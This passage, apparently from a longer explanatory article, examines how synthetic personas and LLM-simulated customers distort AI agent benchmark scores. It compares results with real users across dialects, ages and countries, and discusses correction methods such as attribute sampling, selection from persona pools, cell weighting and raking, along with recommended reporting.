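Here $s_i^{\text{human}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ are the success rates with real and simulated customers on tasks at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an overestimate at one level cannot cancel an underestimate at another. A perfect match at every level would give zero. The American result was 15.1 percentage points.

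More than half of that came from two difficulty levels. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans.

Part of this error would have appeared even if real and simulated customers had behaved identically. If the agent solves a task 20% of the time in the long run, it will fail all five trial runs about a third of the time, and the task will then look easier in later runs. If the tasks' long-run success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, repeating the simulation would give a calibration error of about 9 points. The error would be smaller if the agent solved most tasks nearly always or almost never.

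Differences between groups are more trustworthy, because every group's results face the same simulated rates.

| Group | Age | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | All | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | All | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
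| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulation was much more accurate for speakers of Standard American English than for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap in success rates between the two groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Everyone in the first group was White and everyone in the second was Black, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the groups.

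Age mattered less consistently. Calibration error ranged from 11.3 to 14.5 across age groups of Standard American English speakers and from 18.9 to 21.6 across those of African American Vernacular English speakers, but it did not rise steadily with age for either dialect. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. Outside the United States, however, the researchers could recruit only adults under 35, so the study cannot show how the agent would perform with older customers in countries such as Kenya.

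Differences in how the simulated customers talked may partly explain the mismatch. They used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for real people, and asked questions roughly twice as often. When the researchers told the simulated customers to be less polite, the calibration error fell for some of the worst-matched groups.

Failures with simulated and real customers also had different causes. In 45 failed conversations of each kind, the researchers blamed the agent for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the real ones. They blamed the customer for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the real ones. Real people misread instructions, leave things out or accept part of what they asked for. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might never improve how it handles a confused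 customer.

The choice of model to play the customer also affects an agent's score. On all 115 shopping tasks, with the same demographic mix, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This difference of almost nine points is slightly larger than agent A's composition error in the earlier example. The newer model may have seen the benchmark during training.

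The study compares simulated customers with each group of real people separately, so it measures response error. It doesn't test whether giving the simulated customers personas would have reduced that error. A simulated customer described as a 60-year-old speaker of African American Vernacular English might have responded more like real people in that group, or might have been a caricature of them.

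### Changing only the mix

No published experiment appears to change only the demographic mix of a benchmark's personas and measure the effect on the score. *Necessary for What?* is the closest, but it studies surveys. It replaced real respondents' demographic records with census data or synthetic personas. The real records had improved estimates for the whole population only slightly, and with openly available models, most of that small improvement remained after the replacement.

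This could mean that the exact mix doesn't matter much, but it could also happen because models make groups too similar, as the same study found. A simulator that gives every group nearly the same answer will produce nearly the same total for any mix. In that case, response error would be hiding composition error, and a better simulator would make the result more sensitive to who is in the persona set.

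Another recent experiment varied how models create synthetic respondents. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post, describes a survey about plant-based meat that Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran in three weekly waves. They compared three samples of real people with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. Some datasets came from a single request for a batch of respondents, some from adding respondents one at a time, and some from writing a diverse set of personas and then expanding it. The synthetic samples reproduced their own results over time better than they reproduced people's. Each method can change both who the respondents are and what they answer, so the comparison can't separate errors in the sample's makeup from errors in its answers.

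The figures for real shoppers allow a rough calculation of how much the mix of dialects alone can change the result. Seshadri and colleagues recruited similar numbers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English speakers, so the overall success rate of 45.2% is close to halfway between the two groups' rates of 50.6% and 39.4%. If only one in ten customers spoke African American Vernacular English, the overall rate would be 49.5%. The agent would look four points better even though nobody's behaviour had changed. Its success rate would also almost match the simulated average of 50%, although the simulation would be as inaccurate for each group as before.

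A benchmark's developers could test the effect of demographic skew directly by running enough personas from each group to get a reliable success rate for it and publishing those rates. Anyone could then calculate the overall score for a country's residents, a product's customers or the skewed mix that a model invents, without running new conversations. Running the same tasks with real people from each group would show how much of the remaining error comes from the simulation.

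## Can the skew be corrected?

A designer can try to prevent skew by changing the prompt or by drawing some attributes from official data. Once the personas exist, the designer can select a less skewed subset from a larger pool or give some personas more weight than others. All of these methods can reduce composition error, but they mostly leave response error unchanged because the same models still play the personas.

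### Asking for diversity

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, but this has worked poorly. When Ahmad and colleagues tried it, GPT-4o still produced 100 applicants for master's degrees, and the models that Bian and colleagues tested still invented too many professionals. When Salminen and colleagues requested 30 people at a time, they got a fairly wide range of ages but almost nobody aged 65 or over.

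Even when such an instruction works, the model determines the proportions. Suppose the instruction made the three age groups in the invented population equal in size. The total variation distance (TVD) would fall from 0.40 to 0.11. Agent A would score 66.7% instead of its true 69.6%, and agent B would score 73.0% instead of 73.2%. Agent B would correctly rank first, but its lead would be 6.3 points rather than 3.6.

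Asking a model for the whole distribution at once is more promising. In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o could describe a distribution almost perfectly even though it could not draw from it. A designer could ask the model for a table of ages and have an ordinary program draw each persona's age from it. This would prevent the model from repeating the same few ages, but any mistake in the table would carry over to the personas. The models that generated survey data for Colorado and Mississippi got education nearly right but included too few people without health insurance. A designer has little reason to ask a model for a table when an official one exists.

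### Drawing attributes before the model writes

For the PERSONA testbed, Castricato and colleagues drew attributes from individual census records rather than published tables. Each record lists one respondent's age, schooling and income together, which preserves the correlations between them.

The program replaced the roughly 8.5% of profiles that GPT-4 rejected. This cannot have changed any group's share by more than about 8.5 percentage points, but the rejected profiles may have mostly described unusual people. If all the attributes in a profile came from one census record, somebody had that combination and GPT-4 was wrong to call it impossible. If the program mixed attributes from different records, some of the rejected combinations probably were impossible. Counting the rejected profiles by age and education would show which groups lost the most profiles.

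The testbed's developers compare the finished set of personas with the census in charts, but don't calculate a distance between them. They also ran a human check, in which 80 people each imitated one of 20 personas and answered ten questions as that person. GPT-4's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This check doesn't measure response error, because the participants were also imitating the personas. If they and GPT-4 share the same stereotype of a retired farmer, they will agree about what he prefers even if real retired farmers prefer something else.

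Nemotron-Personas-USA, the American counterpart of NVIDIA's Korean dataset, is much larger, with a million records in its current version. NVIDIA built it from Census Bureau statistics using a statistical model. Bae compared women's share of ten occupations in the dataset with the 2024 American Community Survey. In five of them, the dataset's share was less than 0.8 or more than 1.25 times the official share. Construction labourers, mentioned earlier, are the most extreme case, but women's share of software developers is 18.5 percentage points too high, and their share of customer service representatives is 26 points too low.

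The errors in the American set resemble those in the Korean set, whose generator treats some influences on occupation as independent. Whatever the cause, even careful sampling from the American set will produce too many female construction labourers.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a check that cannot detect this problem. To train an assistant that offers help without being asked, they drew 1,000 personas from version 1.0 of the American dataset. They compared the sample with the 100,000 adults it came from on seven attributes, including age, education, occupation and region. The total variation distance (TVD) was between 0.014 and 0.037, and no category differed by more than three percentage points. A random draw of 1,000 people would typically have a TVD of about 0.03 for an attribute with six or seven equal groups, so the sample matches its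 source about as closely as a random sample would.

But the comparison was with the source dataset, not the census, so the sample would have passed even if the source had contained no older people. Bae examined the later, larger version, so the errors in version 1.0 may differ in size.

Xuan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each persona, then compared the results with official data from the 2024 American Time Use Survey. They first reweighted the survey's respondents to match the personas on age, gender, education, work status and an estimate of whether they had a spouse. Work and productivity still made up 24.0% of the personas' activities, compared with 6.5% for the matched respondents. The personas had less entertainment (10.0% compared with 17.4%) and less travel (8.0% compared with 17.4%). Over all eight types of activity, the total variation distance (TVD) is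 about 0.25.

This gap is mostly response error. The demographic mix can explain little of it, because the two groups match on the most relevant attributes. Xuan and colleagues consider the schedules plausible enough for training, but note that they lean towards situations where an assistant could be useful. The schedules would be a poor basis for estimating how often an assistant interrupts people at work.

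Drawing attributes first is still the most direct way to fix composition error, but it fixes only the attributes and combinations that the program draws. Quotas like PersonaFactory's guarantee coverage rather than realistic proportions. If a program sets each persona's age and a model then chooses their education, education may be as skewed as before even when the ages are accurate.

### Selecting from a large pool

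Another approach is to collect far more personas than necessary and keep those whose answers, taken together, look like real people's. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, built a pool of more than 160,000 personas from blogs, Reddit posts and tweets. A language model summarised each author who had at least six suitable posts. Another model scored the summaries for faithfulness and other qualities, and about 30% failed.

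The selection uses a 50-item questionnaire that measures five broad personality traits, such as extraversion. A model answers it as each persona, and the algorithm compares these answers with those of about a million people from 223 countries and regions. For persona $i$, with answers $x_i$, it calculates

$$w_i=\frac{\hat r_{\text{human}}(x_i)}{\hat r_{\text{persona}}(x_i)}$$

The numerator estimates how common such answers are among real people, and the denominator estimates how common they are in the pool. A value of 2 means people who answer this way are twice as common in reality as in the pool. The algorithm ranks the personas by this ratio and discards the lowest 30%, whose answers are the most over-represented.

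It then uses optimal transport, a method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Here the cost of matching a persona with a real person is the squared difference between their answers, added up over the questions. Each persona ends up with an average cost $\bar c_i$, and the program draws the final 5,000 with probabilities

$$\pi_i\propto e^{-\bar c_i/\tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the draw favours personas that are close to the people they match. Favouring close matches does not guarantee the right proportions, because it could also favour personas with average answers over those with extreme answers, so the results need checking.

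Hu and colleagues tested the selected set on the original questionnaire and on three others, which measured qualities such as perseverance and concern for the future. The figures below are averages of four measures of distance from human answers, so lower is better.

| Persona set | Questionnaire used for selection | Three other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Invented by GPT-4o | 0.420 | 0.441 |
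| NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas | 0.417 | 0.441 |
| Bavard, the best public set | 0.383 | 0.337 |
| Random 5,000 from the pool | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| Selected 5,000 | 0.186 | 0.226 |

The selected set is the closest to human answers in both columns, but collecting a better pool of personas seems to have helped more than selecting from it. On the original questionnaire, selection reduced the distance by 29% compared with a random draw from the same pool. On the other three, selection reduced it by only 5%, and the random draw accounted for about nine-tenths of the improvement over the best public set.

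It is also unclear how much this reduces demographic skew. The algorithm doesn't use age, education or country, and the results aren't broken down by them. Two groups could answer a personality questionnaire similarly but differ widely in age. People who write long posts on Reddit are not a cross-section of the public, and neither are people who take a personality test on a website.

The method can also hide response error instead of removing it. The algorithm selects personas based on the answers a model gives on their behalf. If the model makes every persona's answers too agreeable, the algorithm will favour personas whose descriptions are unusually disagreeable, and the average will come out right. The two errors cancel on this questionnaire but might not on another task or with another model.

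Hu and colleagues also adapt their set to particular groups. A search program finds the personas closest to a request, such as one for people from Hong Kong, and Qwen2.5 uses them as examples to generate new ones. Compared with the unselected pool, this method reduced one measure of distance from human survey answers by 34% for American teenagers, but by only 2–7% for East Asia, North America and western Europe.

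The model can also add new details when it rewrites a persona. The published examples include three adults: a 28-year-old graphic designer in Hong Kong, a 25-year-old in Munich who works in tech, and a 32-year-old marketing professional near Chicago. All three were already young in the original personas, but the model added their jobs.

### What 8.3 billion records can establish

MatrAIx combines sampling with selection. Its full collection has about as many records as there are people in the world, but this doesn't make it representative, because errors in its demographic mix don't depend on the number of records. Most of the project's own tests used about 1,000 personas per model.

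The graph that generates the synthetic records prevents obvious contradictions. A filter with 21 fixed rules rejected about one record in 42,000, whereas GPT-4, judging personas in the PERSONA testbed, rejected one in twelve. The rules remove impossible combinations, such as a young child with an adult work history, but keep rare ones.

Removing duplicates is more questionable in a set meant to represent a population. Li and colleagues compare the synthetic records in MatrAIx on 14 attributes and keep only one from each group of matches. Many real people would match on all 14, and the most common kinds of people lose the most records. But this step removed only about 2.5% of the synthetic records, so it cannot have changed any group's share of them by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

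Most users will work with the public release of almost a million records. About 600,000 of these come from information about real people.

| Source | Records | Share of release |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400,000 | 40.0% |
| Wikipedia biographies | 323,438 | 32.3% |
| Survey of software developers | 113,120 | 11.3% |
| Amazon reviewers | 97,915 | 9.8% |
| General Social Survey | 63,532 | 6.4% |
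| PRISM participants and volunteers | 1,842 | 0.2% |

Nearly a third of the records describe people notable enough for a Wikipedia biography, and another ninth come from a survey of software developers. To compensate, the builders choose synthetic records that bring the whole release closer to world figures for age, region, gender and whether people live in towns or the countryside. For each category, the number of synthetic records they need is

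$$r=p\,(H+400{,}000)-h$$

Here $p$ is the category's share of the population, $H$ is the number of human-derived records in which the attribute is known, and $h$ is the number of those records in the category. Suppose an age group is 10% of the population but already has 150,000 human-derived records. If every record includes an age, the release should contain about 100,000 people of that age, so the formula gives about −50,000. Adding synthetic records cannot remove anyone, so the group still makes up at least 15% of the release. The builders publish such shortfalls with the data.

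They adjust only these four attributes, each one separately. They don't adjust education or occupation, so this step does not offset the large number of developers. Many records also have gaps. Those from the General Social Survey, for example, take their values from 18 survey variables and leave the other attributes blank. A user who selects people by one of those blank attributes may lose nearly all of them.

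The strongest evidence that the personas affect behaviour comes from a test of ten traits, such as politeness, use of emoji and how someone comments code. A judge model rated the simulated users as behaving as described in 366 of 400 trials (91.5%). This shows that models can follow an explicit description of someone's style, but not that a persona described only as a 70-year-old villager uses an app as a real villager would.

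In the same project, the share of personas who chose the paid plan on one product page ranged from 23.2% to 93.9%, depending on which of three models played them. The personas were identical, so composition cannot explain the difference. At least one of the models must have missed the share of real people who would choose the plan by 35 points or more. Li and colleagues describe such results as hypotheses to test on people, and recommend repeating important evaluations with a different model playing the users.

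### Reweighting

Reweighting changes how much each persona counts without changing the personas themselves. The simplest version uses cell weights, the ratios of population share to persona share introduced earlier. For the three age groups in the invented example, the weights are 0.5, 2 and 22. They lower agent A's score from 77.8% to 69.6%, its true success rate in the population.

The cost is precision, because ten older personas now stand for more than a fifth of the population. Survey researchers measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give roughly the same precision:

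$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 1,000 personas, of whom 800, 190 and 10 are in the three groups, the weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to

$$800\times0.5^2+190\times2^2+10\times22^2=5{,}800$$

The effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 5,800, or about 172, so the margin of error of agent A's score grows from about 3 points to about 7. Each conversation with an older persona now moves the score by 2.2 points. If agent A had succeeded with seven of the ten instead of five, its weighted score would be 74.0%, and it would overtake agent B.

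Pollsters have to live with this problem because older respondents are expensive to find, but a designer can usually generate more older personas. Adding 210 of them to the example would raise the effective sample size from 172 to about 847. The calculation would exaggerate the gain if the new personas differed only in details such as their hobbies. Weighting can't correct for a group with no personas at all, so the designer has to generate some.

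Cell weights also require official figures for every combination of the chosen attributes. Raking, which pollsters call rim weighting, needs only the totals for each attribute. It adjusts the weights to match one attribute, then the next, and repeats until all the totals match. The table shows raking applied to 100 invented personas. The population is the same as before, but with its two older age groups merged.

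| Group | Personas | After matching age | After matching education | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 60 | 30 | 16 | 20 |
| Under 40, no degree | 20 | 10 | 24 | 20 |
| 40 and over, degree | 15 | 45 | 24 | 20 |
| 40 and over, no degree | 5 | 15 | 36 | 40 |

The under-40s are 80% of the personas but should be 40%, so raking halves their weights and triples everyone else's. Graduates then make up 75% of the weighted total but should be 40%, so raking multiplies their weights by 0.53 and those of non-graduates by 2.4. In this example the age shares are still correct after the second step, but usually they shift slightly and the program has to repeat both adjustments.

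Both totals now match, but the combinations of age and education are still wrong. In the population, half of people under 40 have a degree, compared with a third of those 40 and over. Among the weighted personas, the figure is 40% for both age groups, because age and education were unrelated in the original set and raking does not create a relationship between them. The remaining TVD is 0.08, which cell weights would remove, since no group is empty.

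Song and Hong applied both methods to the million Korean personas, which were already close to the official figures. They raked the personas to match sex, age group and province in each of 19 monthly editions of the resident register. Before raking, the distance over combinations of the three attributes varied by 0.0147 between the best and worst months. Afterwards it varied by 0.0027. Raking therefore removes most of the effect of the population's ageing since the dataset's release, but leaves a distance of 0.007 to 0.009.

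Reweighting works best when the personas already nearly match the population, as the Korean set did. For April 2026, its cell weights ranged from 0.87 to 1.24, and the million records still had an effective sample size of about 998,000. Korean rules for election polls allow weights between 0.7 and 1.5, so a pollster could use these weights but not the weight of 22 in the invented example.

Finer groups can be empty even with a million records. When Song and Hong used single years of age, 25 of the 2,754 combinations had no personas. Smaller samples can miss some of the 204 original groups too. The smallest of these has 246 records, and about 78% of random samples of 1,000 personas would include none of them. Anyone who draws a smaller set from the Korean data therefore has to check for empty groups again.

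Weights correct only the attributes used to calculate them. Weighting a persona set by age, for example, will not correct its surplus of graduates, except where age and education are correlated. Song and Hong cite a 2014 Korean simulation study of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error.

Weighting also cannot correct the error when a model portrays a group inaccurately. If agent A succeeded with 70% of simulated older customers but would succeed with only 50% of real ones, its weighted score would be 74.0% instead of 69.6%. Even though the weighted ages would match the population exactly, the 4.4-point error would remain until somebody tested the agent with older people.

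### What a benchmark should report

Readers can judge most of these problems for themselves if a benchmark's developers publish a few facts about the persona set. The table shows a possible entry for an invented test of a phone company's agent.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | All adults living in the country, including foreign residents |
| Reference source and date | National census, November 2025 |
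| Who set each attribute | A program drew age and sex from census data; a model chose education and occupation |
| Joint counts | Number of personas for each combination of age, sex and education |
| Empty groups | Nobody aged 65 or over without a degree |
| Scores by group | Under 40: 80% of 800; 40–64: 70% of 190; 65 and over: 50% of 10 |

According to Song and Hong, providers should identify the reference table and explain how they divided the records among combinations of attributes. Bae recommends that providers distinguish between the totals they sampled and the combinations they checked, and that they list, in machine-readable form, every pair of attributes the generator treats as independent. An auditor could then start with the combinations most likely to be wrong. Bae also recommends disclosing simplified categories. For example, the Korean personas are either on active military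 duty or not, although Korea has six categories of military status.

Joint counts show which groups are too small to support a conclusion, so scores by group need the number of personas beside them. Neither the counts nor the scores measure response error, so the report should also name the model that played the personas and describe any comparison with real people.

Developers should count the personas who finished the test as well as those they selected. MatrAIx records both the group a tester requested and the group that ran, and it keeps failed trials in the count instead of quietly replacing them. If simulated customers with poor digital skills crash or run out of time more often than others, dropping their conversations would skew a persona set that was balanced at the start.
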